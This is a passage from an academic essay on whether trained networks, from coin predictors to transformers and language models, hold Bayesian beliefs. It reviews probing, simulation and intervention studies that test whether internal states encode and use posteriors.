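| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite values, and rephrasing changes nothing | The recovered probabilities form a single distribution, and reordering the tosses changes nothing |
| Uniformity | The same probe works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers | The same probe works for short and long sequences |
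| Use | Moving the state towards "false" makes the answers worse | Changing the state changes the prediction by the right amount |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue against relying on accuracy or coherence alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy and got good results on their own collections of sentences, but these contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

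Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence, which researchers can test without knowing which sentences are true. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties other than being believed by the model are also coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners. Burns and colleagues' method also proved fragile when the wording changed.

Probes on the coin predictor can mislead in the same way. After 100 heads in 150 tosses, the posterior mean is 0.664 and the observed share of heads is 0.667, so a probe that recovered the share would seem to have recovered the posterior mean. The two values are easier to distinguish in short sequences such as heads, tails, heads.

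For meta-learned agents, accuracy has to mean agreement with the Bayesian posterior rather than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein judge a language model's beliefs by whether they are true, because it is hard to say what a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. They allow that reasonableness might be the better criterion for a model trained on specially prepared data. The coin predictor is an ideal case for that criterion, because Bayes' rule determines exactly what it ought to believe.

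Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction marking truth in a model's activations can differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against uniformity. They accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal, but they think it would then have no single representation of truth for researchers to use. Similarly, a coin predictor that stored its counts in one form for the first ten tosses and another afterwards would be awkward to study, but it could still meet the four conditions if its later computation handled both forms correctly.

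It is easier to test whether the coin predictor uses a represented posterior than whether a language model uses a represented belief. Each posterior has one best output, so researchers know how the output should change when they alter the posterior. Grammatical number in a language model is similar. If a researcher changes the model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and researchers do not know how the model combines its beliefs with everything else.

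Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave out how beliefs should change over time. This is central for meta-learned agents, so their list also needs the condition on updating.

Their reason for looking inside language models is also partly practical. They concede that many theories of belief do not require internal representations. But the usual ways of finding out a person's probabilities do not work on a language model, because it cannot collect the winnings from a bet. Researchers can, however, read and alter all its activations. This reason is weaker for the coin predictor, which outputs a probability after any history a researcher chooses and is trained to get that probability right. A representationalist about the coin predictor needs the stronger claim that an internal representation is part of what belief is.

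### Whether two counts represent a posterior

Suppose the counting predictor passes every test. After heads, tails, heads, its state is (2,1). We can call this state a posterior of Beta(3,2) or a record of two heads and one tail. The record would be correct whatever the prior was, and an observer could use it to compute the posterior even if the machine never did.

On a strict answer, the machine represents a posterior only if it explicitly encodes uncertainty. For example, it could have nine units for biases from 0.1 to 0.9, with each unit's activity giving the probability of that bias. Nothing in the counting machine corresponds to the posterior's standard deviation of 0.2. Its state does not store the prior either, since the prior appears only in the output rule that adds one to each count. The counts are enough to work out that the probability that the coin favours heads is 11/16, but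 the machine cannot do this calculation.

The liberal answer is that a sufficient statistic is enough if the machine uses it in the right way. Let p be the current prediction and n the number of tosses so far, and let x be 1 if the next toss lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The counting machine's next prediction is then

p′ = p + (x − p)/(n + 3)

Here n functions as a measure of uncertainty, because each new toss moves the prediction less as n grows. So the counts affect both what the machine predicts and how much a new toss changes that prediction.

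A second machine could store p and n instead of the two counts. Each pair of numbers determines the other, and the two machines respond identically to every toss. A strict representationalist who credits only the second machine with uncertainty, because it seems to encode an estimate and the amount of evidence behind it, has to explain why the format matters so much. The nine units raise the same problem, because their activities are also just numbers until something uses them as probabilities.

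Shea mentions the question of whether the brain encodes single quantities or probability distributions as an example of a dispute about content, but he does not settle it. His test supports two different answers about the coin predictor. The number of past heads explains good predictions only because it correlates with the coin's bias, just as brightness explained the device's arrival only because it correlated with position. This suggests that the counts represent the bias. But Shea also allows different stages of a computation to have different contents. In his account of a monkey that picks the fuller of two buckets, the monkey adds up the objects on each side before comparing the totals. By analogy, the coin predictor might count the heads, count the tails, and only then estimate what comes next, in which case the counts represent past flips.

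Shea accepts that simple systems have somewhat indeterminate contents, and the counting predictor may be such a system. The liberal answer still seems better for deciding whether the machine has a degree of belief, because it depends on what the state does and not on how the machine stores it. The strict answer does identify a difference in what else a machine could do with its state. If an agent used the same counts to predict payouts, decide which slot machine was worth exploring and judge when to stop, the counts would be harder to dismiss as a mere tally. Ward (2026) similarly proposes that states that direct behaviour count as representations only if they can bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour.

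### Hidden detail and the explanation of success

Interpretivists object that the representational standard makes belief depend on internal details that may never be discovered. People explained one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs long before anyone could examine a living brain. If a scan showed that a friend's brain produced all the right behaviour without any state that met the four conditions, it would be strange to conclude that the friend had never believed the shops were open. Similarly, a representationalist may have to attribute beliefs to only one of two coin predictors, even though nobody could tell them apart by using them.

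Representationalists usually reply that internal representations explain why behaviour succeeds. If attributing a belief only summarises a pattern in behaviour, it is hard to see how the belief could explain that pattern. Ramsey finds the intentional stance uninformative for the related reason that one can take it even towards a rock. On Shea's account, a correct representation explains success and a misrepresentation explains failure.

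The faulty counter shows how inspecting the internal state helps predict errors. When its memory contains an extra head, the predictor outputs 2/3 instead of 3/5, and if the next toss lands tails, it outputs 4/7 instead of 1/2. Someone who has seen the state (3,1) can tell that the machine is updating correctly from a wrong starting point, and can calculate all its later errors in advance. An interpreter could make the same predictions by attributing to the machine a false belief that there had been another head, but only after the outputs had started to go wrong.

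Representationalists face a similar challenge. An engineer who knows the counters and the output rule can calculate the same errors without calling anything a belief. Shea discusses this worry through Ramsey's example of a rifle, where saying that the firing pin represents the movement of the user's finger would only relabel a chain of causes we already understand. Shea answers that representations connect internal states to the things outside on which success depends. The engineer's calculation explains why the machine outputs 3/5 after heads, tails, heads, but to explain why 3/5 is a good prediction, the engineer has to mention the coin. An interpretivist can also mention the coin and add that training produced the good predictions. But training could also have produced them in a table, so citing training does not explain how this particular machine gets them right.

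## Testing whether internal states carry the posterior

A trained coin predictor might use a pair of counters, a table or something quite different, and the numbers in its memory are unlabeled. Researchers usually begin by *decoding*. They run the network on many histories, record its internal state after each one, and train a probe to recover the correct posterior from that state. They then test the probe on histories it was not trained on. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's estimates account for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

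### Decoding beliefs from recurrent networks

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring. In one task, the agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a signal indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. It must cross a 50-step corridor before it can use the signal. The researchers knew the rules of the maze, so they could calculate the correct belief state at every step. They then measured the *mutual information* between that belief state and the network's memory, which is how much information, in bits, each gives about the other.

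In the basic version of the maze, the history determines where the agent is, so the correct belief is always certain. There are 102 possible situations, counting each place once for each location of the treasure, and an optimal agent meets them all equally often. Any memory could therefore reveal at most log₂(102), or 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. An agent needs far less information to choose its moves, since it only has to keep walking and remember which way to turn. But these networks had to estimate future reward, which falls by 2 per cent with each step of delay. A treasure worth 4 is worth about 1.5 from 50 steps away, so the estimate depends on the agent's position.

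Agents whose memories carried more information about the belief state also tended to get more reward. The correlation was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other environments. Some of this correlation may exist only because longer training raised both quantities. Better evidence that training selects useful information comes from versions with extra variables that changed at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the memory carried more information about the relevant part of the belief state and less about the irrelevant part. With four extra variables, however, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

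*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) models an experiment in which mice smell an odour and receive a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no drink comes in one trial in ten. An ideal reasoner would start with a probability of 0.1 that no drink will come. If none has come by the time half of the drinks would have arrived, this probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, and after 2.8 seconds without a drink it is 1. The full belief state consists of 25 probabilities, one for each point the trial might have reached.

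Hennig and colleagues trained networks of 50 units to predict future reward, a single number. A linear probe, which can only add up the units' activities with fixed weights, then recovered the belief states with an average R² of 0.67, up from 0.41 before training. In the version where the drink always came, the figures were 0.61 and 0.38. Training only to predict reward therefore made the belief states easier to decode. Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, but the belief states were much harder to decode from them. Predicting reward in this task requires only a coarse summary of the belief state, which a small network can learn without learning the rest.

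### Decoding beliefs from transformers

A coarse summary of the past is usually not enough to predict a whole sequence. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 can infer that the next digit is the random one, so the probability of a 0 is 1/2. If the observer sees 1, 0 instead, there are two equally likely cases. Either the 0 was the random digit and the next digit is 0, or the 1 was the random digit and the next digit is 1. The probability of a 0 is again 1/2. But if the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after 0, 1, 0 must be 0, while the digit after 1, 0, 0 must be 1, so two belief states that give the same prediction for the next digit can still differ about the one after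 it.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points that can arise form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the transformer's *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The probe's estimates reproduced the fractal from 64 activations.

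The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the transformer's architecture alone. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the remaining 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong input, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so a linear probe could not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

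In Mess3, different belief states also give different predictions for the next symbol, so the probe might have been reading the predictions instead of the belief states. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² of 0.95) but not the distances between the next predictions (R² of 0.31). This suggests that the transformer also represented differences between belief states that affect only its predictions of later symbols.

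However, Shai and colleagues could decode these 36 belief states only by joining the activations from all the layers. No single step of a transformer's computation reads all its layers at once, so the information is present in a weaker sense than it would be in two counters that feed the same output rule. The researchers also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly but whose belief states are not linearly decodable, so perfect prediction does not require the format that training produced. They say they have not directly tested whether the trained transformer uses these representations for Bayesian updating.

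Later studies extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that a transformer's architecture, particularly its attention mechanism, makes its belief updates differ from the ideal Bayesian ones. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that, for data from several independent processes, transformers represent the belief about each process separately. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same for two processes that respond to each other. A linear probe recovered the belief about each one with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the residual stream. Separate beliefs take less space than a joint one. If both processes have three hidden states and the second also has three possible outputs to keep track of, a joint belief state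 takes 26 numbers, while two separate ones take 10 in total. Ehrlich and colleagues call the decoding results only correlational evidence and, like Mohammadpour and Franke, go on to alter the representations directly.

Like the coin predictor, these transformers learned from the processes they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead used six existing language models. They gave each language model a 20,000-letter prompt from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled or random belief states scored extremely low. Probes also found more information about the belief states than the next-letter predictions alone would supply, except for Mess3, where in theory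 there is no more to find.

The largest of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters. In most cases, a separate readout trained on a model's internal activations predicted better than the model itself. So some of the information that a probe finds may have little effect on the output.

### What a probe can find in an untrained network

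Hennig and colleagues' untrained networks already had an R² of about 0.4, although nothing in them had adapted to the task. A machine whose memory is a single number m shows how this can happen. Let x be 1 for heads and 2 for tails, and let the machine update its memory by the fixed rule

m′ = (m + x)/10

The memory starts at 0. Heads changes it to 0.1, tails then changes it to 0.21, and a second head changes it to 0.121. The digits record every toss, with the latest first, so tails, heads, heads gives 0.112 and heads, heads, tails gives 0.211. If the memory was precise enough, a probe that counted the 1s and 2s would recover the correct posterior after any of these sequences. The machine would still have learned nothing about coins, since the probe would do all the counting.

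A randomly connected recurrent network can behave in much the same way. Each input disturbs its activity, the disturbance fades slowly, and different input histories tend to leave the network in different states. Mikulik and colleagues call this a "reservoir effect", after a method that keeps a network's random connections fixed and trains only the readout.

Allowing only linear probes, which can't count digits, avoids the problem for the single-number machine but not in general. If a network stored the last twenty tosses in twenty separate units, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a linear probe could count the heads by summing the units. Hennig and colleagues confirmed that the problem arises in practice. They trained only a linear readout on networks with suitably scaled random connections. These networks could predict reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and another linear readout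 could recover the belief states.

Mutual information is even more permissive, because it counts any kind of dependence. A perfect record of the history would get the maximum score, since the history determines the belief state. Lambrechts and colleagues found that scores rose during training, which suggests that training made the belief state easier for their estimator to detect, but doesn't show that the memory was organised around it.

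The trained and untrained networks in Hennig and colleagues' study differed in how their states changed over time. After an odour with no drink, an ideal reasoner returns to believing it is between trials once the drink can no longer come, about 15 time steps later. The trained networks' activity returned to its resting point on roughly that schedule, but in the best of the untrained networks, which had random connections, this took around 200 steps. All the trained networks also took longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, as the belief states do, while the random ones showed no such difference on average. Comparing how states change, as well as what they contain, therefore helps to distinguish a belief state from a mere record of events.

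### Comparing whole machines

Simulation makes this comparison systematic. Let machine A update its memory by the rule g_A and produce outputs by the rule f_A, and let machine B have the corresponding rules g_B and f_B. A function φ translates each state of A into a state of B, including A's starting state into B's. Machine B simulates machine A if, for every input x and every state m that A can reach,

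φ(g_A(x, m)) = g_B(x, φ(m))  
f_A(x, m) = f_B(x, φ(m))

The first equation means that updating A and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating B. The second means that the outputs agree.

The machine that counts heads and tails simulates a machine that stores the complete list of tosses and predicts correctly. The translation counts the entries in the list, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both become (2,1). But the list machine does not simulate the counting machine, because a translation in that direction would have to turn (2,1) into one particular list, such as heads-tails-heads, which would be wrong whenever the tosses had come in another order. Mikulik and colleagues treat two machines as computationally equivalent only if each simulates the other.

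The two directions of translation are not equally informative. Translating a network's states into Bayesian ones is decoding plus a check on the output. If the network predicts correctly and a probe recovers the right posterior, the check must succeed, because the Bayesian machine turns the right posterior into the right prediction. Only translating from the Bayesian machine to the network can reveal that the network distinguishes histories that the Bayesian machine treats as the same.

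#### The experiment on 14 tasks

Mikulik and colleagues applied the test to ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, with episodes of 20 steps. Three of the prediction tasks used coins, with priors Beta(1,1), Beta(0.5,0.5) and Beta(1,5). Another three used an event with three possible outcomes, and in the other four the network predicted a number drawn from an exponential or a normal distribution. The bandits had two arms, with either all-or-nothing or normally distributed payouts. The prediction networks had a memory of 64 numbers, and the bandit networks had a memory of 512. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights.

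To compare behaviour on the prediction tasks, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two machines' predictions over the 20 steps and averaged the total over 500 episodes. On bandit tasks, different policies can be equally good, so they compared the rewards instead. By these measures, they found that trained networks behave almost exactly like the Bayesian machines.

For the internal comparison, they gave both machines the same inputs. They reduced the network's memory to its main directions of variation (*principal components*), keeping one for each number in the Bayesian statistic, or two for a coin. They trained a separate network on 500 episodes to translate between the machines' states, and tested it on 500 others. The *state dissimilarity* is the average squared difference between the translated state and the target machine's actual state. To find the *output dissimilarity*,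 they put the translated state into the target machine and measured how much its output differed from the original machine's.

Translation from the network to the Bayesian machine worked well, with low output dissimilarity on both kinds of task and low state dissimilarity on almost all tasks. In the opposite direction, the translated states were mostly close to the network's own, but the network did not always produce the right output from them. State dissimilarity was also often no lower after training than before, which Mikulik and colleagues attributed to the reservoir effect. They concluded that Bayesian machines simulate the trained networks very well, but that the reverse does not always hold.

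They suspect that a network may have two states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, where the Bayesian machine has one, which would explain this. Training a translator to minimise squared error then pushes its output towards the average of those states, which the network may never enter in normal use. For example, in the single-number machine, the three orders of two heads and a tail are equally likely and give 0.121, 0.112 and 0.211. Their average, 0.148, does not represent any sequence of tosses.

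#### Whether the test could have caused the failure

Some of the errors may come from how Mikulik and colleagues put translated states into the network. For the coin with a uniform prior, the translation supplies only 2 of the state's 64 components, and the researchers set the other 62 to their average values over 500 episodes. The two components account for 94 per cent of the variance in the trained network's memory, and across all 14 tasks the figure is between 88 and 97 per cent. But a component that varies little can still have a large effect on the output if the network gives it a large weight. Before training, when the network could not yet predict the coin, the first two components accounted for 98 per cent of the variance, so the share of variance is weak evidence of what good predictions depend on.

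A network could have exactly one state for each pair of counts, with those states lying on a curved surface in the 64-dimensional space. It would have a minimal statistic and would simulate the Bayesian machine perfectly. Keeping two components and averaging the rest would flatten the surface, and the flattened states might give wrong predictions even though the original states distinguished exactly the histories they should. Conversely, a network could store the order of the tosses entirely in the 62 averaged components and still have low state dissimilarity, because that measure covers only the other two.

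A simple check would be to flatten the network's own states in the same way, without translating them, and measure how much its predictions change. Another would be to compare the distance between the states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads with the distance between states that carry different posteriors. Mikulik and colleagues report neither check. Their explanation is plausible, especially given what Kalburge and Lengyel found in networks trained on other tasks, but we can't tell from the output errors alone how much of the error comes from surplus memory and how much from the flattening.

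### Agents trained to predict as well as act

Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison with two kinds of agent on six classes of task. Both agents have a recurrent memory of 256 units, followed by a *bottleneck* of 4 to 16 numbers, which is the only input to the part of the network that chooses actions. In the conventional agent, reward trains the whole network. In the other, the memory and bottleneck learn to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions. A penalty also discourages the bottleneck from changing more than these predictions require.

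The tasks included the ordinary two-armed bandit, the Tiger problem, a bandit whose arms switch between good and bad payouts, a Tiger problem in which the tiger sometimes moves, and a cart that must find a hidden goal. In the sixth task, the "oracle bandit", one of ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays less than 1 on average, but the size of its payout identifies the best arm. The agent has six pulls in an episode, so it should pull the eleventh arm first and then the arm it identifies.

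Both agents earned close to the best possible return on most tasks. Only the predictive agent did so on the oracle bandit and the hardest Tiger problem, where the tiger moves and the sounds are only 70 per cent reliable. On the oracle bandit, the conventional agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use the information consistently.

The table gives the state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100, when translating from the Bayesian belief state to the network's state. Lower values mean that the belief state determines the network's state more closely.

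| Task | Bottleneck, conventional | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent memory, conventional | Recurrent memory, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Bandit with changing payouts | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Tiger, 80% reliable sounds | 8.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Moving tiger, 70% reliable sounds | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
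| Cart with hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

The predictive agent's bottleneck matched the belief state more closely on every task, including those where the two agents earned similar returns. Both agents had bottlenecks of the same size, so a narrow bottleneck alone was not enough to produce the closer match. These values are squared differences between activations, and Kuo and colleagues do not describe adjusting them for the overall size of each network's activations, so small gaps between layers or agents may mean little.

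When the tiger moved and the sounds were 80 per cent reliable, both agents earned nearly the best possible return. Translation from the bottleneck to the belief state was slightly more accurate for the conventional agent, with a dissimilarity of 0.04 compared with 0.10 for the predictive agent. Translation from the belief state to the bottleneck was less accurate for the conventional agent, with a dissimilarity of 6.3 compared with 1.8. The conventional agent's bottleneck contained the belief state but also varied in ways that the belief state did not determine, which decoding alone could have missed.

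The recurrent memory remained far from the belief state in both agents. On the ordinary bandit, the predictive agent's memory scored even worse than the conventional one's. Prediction seems to have produced a compact summary at the bottleneck without removing the surplus information from the recurrent memory. The network computes the bottleneck afresh from that memory at each step, rather than from the bottleneck's previous value, so the requirement that a state change as Bayes' rule demands raises the same question here as it does for a transformer's states.

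Kuo and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the penalty, the match became worse on most of the tasks. On the oracle bandit, the dissimilarity for translation from the bottleneck to the belief state rose from 0.08 to 24.4, but on the bandit with changing payouts, translation from the belief state to the bottleneck improved slightly, from 1.1 to 0.45. Training the memory on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent benefit. They also varied the bottleneck on the oracle bandit from 1 to 32 numbers. Both the returns and the match were poor with one or two numbers, but beyond that, a larger bottleneck did no harm. So a network need not fill spare capacity with surplus history if its training discourages it.

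### Whether surplus memory counts against belief

A coin predictor that keeps the order of the tosses could still have a belief about the coin, as long as the order doesn't affect how it uses the evidence. Similarly, a person may remember the order in which they read three restaurant reviews and still have a single opinion of the restaurant. Reading the reviews in another order would have left their brain in a slightly different state, but we would still say they had an opinion.

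Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's extra detail can be nearly idle in this sense. A state translated from the belief state contains only what the belief state determines, so the translation removes any surplus. In the ordinary Tiger problem with 80 per cent reliable sounds, a translated state was a poor copy of the conventional agent's recurrent memory, with a state dissimilarity of 0.25. Yet the output dissimilarity, which compares returns, was only 0.04, close to the 0.03 for translation in the other direction. The missing detail had little effect on how well the agent did. (Returns are a forgiving measure, however, because different choices can earn the same amount.)

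Surplus memory counts against Bayesian belief when it affects the output, because the network then treats as evidence something that Bayes' rule ignores, such as the order of the tosses. Even then, if the effect is small, it seems better to call the belief slightly irrational than to deny that the network has one.

Kalburge and Lengyel's requirement of a minimal state guards against crediting a network with computation that the probe does, but it also excludes machines that plainly have the right state. Suppose the counting predictor also keeps a record of the tosses that it never uses. Like the lookup table, it then stores the order of the tosses, so neither machine can simulate the plain counting machine, though a probe can recover the posterior from either. Failure to simulate the Bayesian machine therefore counts against a minimal representation, but not by itself against belief. The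 two machines still differ, because an experimenter could change what the counting predictor predicts by altering only its counters, and the lookup table has no counters.

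## Testing use by changing an internal state and watching the output

A probe would recover the correct posterior even from the unused counters beside the lookup table, and trained networks also hold information in places where it does not affect the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe reads the expertise most accurately at layer 8, but changing it there has no effect on the output. Changes begin to affect the output only near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count the objects in an image, the final-layer activations at the objects' positions reveal the count but do not influence the answer. The middle-layer activations at those positions do influence the answer, although they reveal the count only poorly.

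Researchers test whether a network uses a state as a posterior by changing the state and leaving the input alone. If an experimenter changes the counting predictor's state from (2,1) to (1,2), its output should fall from 3/5 to 2/5, and another head should then take the state to (2,2) and raise the output to 1/2. The size of each change matters because almost any damage to a network changes its output. A fall to 1/10 would show that the state affects the output, but not that the network uses it as a posterior.

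### Two routes to the same result

After the experimenter alters the network's state, two procedures must give the same counts. In the first, the network updates on the next toss and the experimenter translates its new state into counts. In the second, the experimenter translates the altered state into counts and the ideal machine updates them on the same toss. The network's outputs must also match the ideal machine's.

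*Causal abstraction* is the general form of this requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an alteration to the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the alteration. Altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the translated alteration to the algorithm and running it.

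Simulation has a similar requirement, but only for states that a machine reaches by itself. The table with unused counters passes that weaker test. Its full state is a stored history plus two counts, and a translation that drops the history gives the right counts and the right output every time. But if an experimenter changes the counts to (1,2) and leaves the history as heads-tails-heads, the table still outputs 3/5, while the ideal machine outputs 2/5. If the experimenter also changed the history to match the new counts, the table's output would fall to 2/5 and the counters would seem responsible. A useful test therefore changes only the state in question, even though this may create a combination that never occurs in normal use.

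### A hidden cause and its two effects

Mohammadpour and Franke applied this kind of test to 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, two layers and a residual stream of 16 numbers. The networks learned to predict sequences of three-symbol groups. Each group describes a cause and its two effects, each of which is either plus or minus. The cause is plus half the time, and each effect independently matches it with probability p. The three contexts have p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six symbols. Because the symbols in a group come in random order, the network sometimes has to predict the cause from one effect and sometimes from both.

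In one context per network, whenever the cause came after both effects, the training program left the prediction of the cause out of the loss and hid the cause's symbol from the attention layers. The network could learn to combine two effects in the other contexts, but was not trained to do so in this one. The training program treated each context this way for 15 networks with different random starting weights.

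An ideal learner tracks the log odds that the cause is plus. A plus effect adds λ = ln(p/(1−p)) and a minus effect subtracts it, so the log odds are ±λ after one effect, ±2λ after two that agree, and 0 after two that disagree. The log odds are infinite once the cause itself has appeared.

| Reliability p | λ | Probability of a plus cause after one plus effect | After two plus effects |
|---|---|---|---|
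| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.9 | 0.988 |

The networks predicted accurately in the situations they had trained on. On the held-out combinations, their average divergence from the Bayesian answer was about ten times the overall average, but still far below a random baseline's. So they had carried over much of what they learned in the other contexts.

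#### How the networks store the evidence

In each network, only one of the two attention layers affects the predictions, the first in 31 networks and the second in the other 14. That layer roughly averages the two symbols seen so far. After this step, a single direction in the residual stream separates evidence for plus from evidence for minus. Mohammadpour and Franke call a state's position along this direction its *belief coordinate*.

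Averaging the effects loses the amount of evidence. Two plus effects average to +1, the same as one, and a plus and a minus average to 0. The coordinate therefore takes only three values, +1, 0 and −1, although the log odds of the cause take five.

The final normalisation layer restores the missing information by dividing the residual stream by its overall size. Part of each symbol's representation identifies the variable it belongs to, and these parts add up to zero across the cause and the two effects. The average of any two is therefore minus half of the third, which makes the residual stream smaller after two symbols than after one. The belief coordinate stays the same when the effects agree, so dividing it by a smaller number makes it larger. In the held-out context, the stream shrinks only 67 per cent as much as in the others. The log odds there are still about λ after one effect, but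 fall short of 2λ after two.

So the posterior is split between the belief coordinate, which holds the direction of the evidence, and the size of the residual stream, which reflects how many effects the network has processed. A probe that read only the coordinate would give the same result after one plus effect as after two.

#### Moving the belief coordinate

Mohammadpour and Franke then moved the state along the belief coordinate without changing the symbols. They did this for all 135 combinations of network and context. After one effect, a shift of one unit should change the log odds of the cause by λ, and on average it changed them by slightly less. After two effects, the same shift had a larger influence, and the increase closely matched the amplification by the normalisation layer.

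A change in the prediction of the cause would not be enough to show that the coordinate acts as a belief, because the coordinate might simply feed the outputs for the cause's two symbols. A belief about the cause should also affect the prediction of the effect that has not yet appeared. If the cause is plus with probability q, that effect is plus with probability r = pq + (1−p)(1−q), which rearranges to

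2r − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With p = 0.8, one plus effect gives q = 0.8 and r = 0.68. Adding a full λ to the log odds should raise q to 0.94 and r to 0.76, and reversing the sign of the belief should lower them to 0.2 and 0.32. In the altered networks, the two predictions followed this relationship across the range of shifts, and the error was smallest in the context where p = 0.9.

This is strong evidence that the coordinate meets the requirement of use. It is less relevant to updating, because Mohammadpour and Franke measured the outputs at the point where they made the change, not the belief after a further symbol. In these networks, an altered belief should have little influence on the next one, because the relevant attention layer attends to the symbols' own representations.

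### Interventions on other networks

Ehrlich and colleagues tested a transformer that held two beliefs about a pair of interacting processes. They replaced one belief with its counterpart from another sequence, left the other in place, and compared the output with the exact Bayesian prediction for the new pair of beliefs. On a scale where 0 per cent is no effect and 100 per cent is the transformer's normal accuracy, the edit reached about 98 per cent. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. However, they made the change in the last layer, so the result concerns how the transformer turns beliefs into predictions. The same method did not work well on some other processes.

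An edit can fail even when the network uses the belief, because a probe can pick out small variations that correlate with the belief but hardly affect the output. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore fitted a mapping from beliefs to activations, the reverse of a probe, and used it to write the new belief into the network. They describe this choice as crucial to their success. The best directions for reading a belief barely overlapped with the best directions for writing it.

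The evidence from large language models is more mixed. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* compares two versions of a nine-billion-parameter model, both trained to recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer. One version learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other from the user's actual choices. To inject a belief, such as that the user strongly prefers cheap flights, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the ideal assistant held that belief and blended the average into the model's own activations.

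The researchers scored each model on whether its recommendation changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same otherwise. A model unaffected by the edit would score about 0.5. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 0.77, but the model trained on user choices scored only 0.52, although a probe could recover beliefs from it too. When the researchers used those beliefs in an explicit expected-value calculation, agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 0.69 to 0.78, compared with a gain of only 0.02 for the Bayesian-trained model. The model trained on user choices therefore seems to contain useful information that has little effect on its recommendations.

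Even in the more successful model, the edit had to cover 33 positions and eight layers, and changing a single position in a single layer had no effect. The edit also stopped working in the upper layers, where a probe could still read the belief. A score based on changed recommendations shows only that the belief shifts choices in the right direction, not whether it shifts them by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

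Balcells and colleagues used a finer measure on their six language models, comparing the next-letter probabilities after an edit with those implied by the injected belief. Edits to the last ten positions worked best in the final third of the layers, where they brought the predictions about as close to the new target as the unmodified model's predictions were to the original one. Injecting a random belief did not have this effect. After edits in early layers, later computation often restored the original prediction. Because a belief state determines the next-letter probabilities, the edits may have worked by changing those probabilities alone. Balcells and colleagues found signs in later layers that the rest of the belief also matters, but could not establish whether it influences predictions further ahead.

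### States that a network never reaches

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily an edit can create an unnatural state. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1,0) with the second coordinate of (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper reports that three common intervention methods all produced states unlike those the network normally produces.

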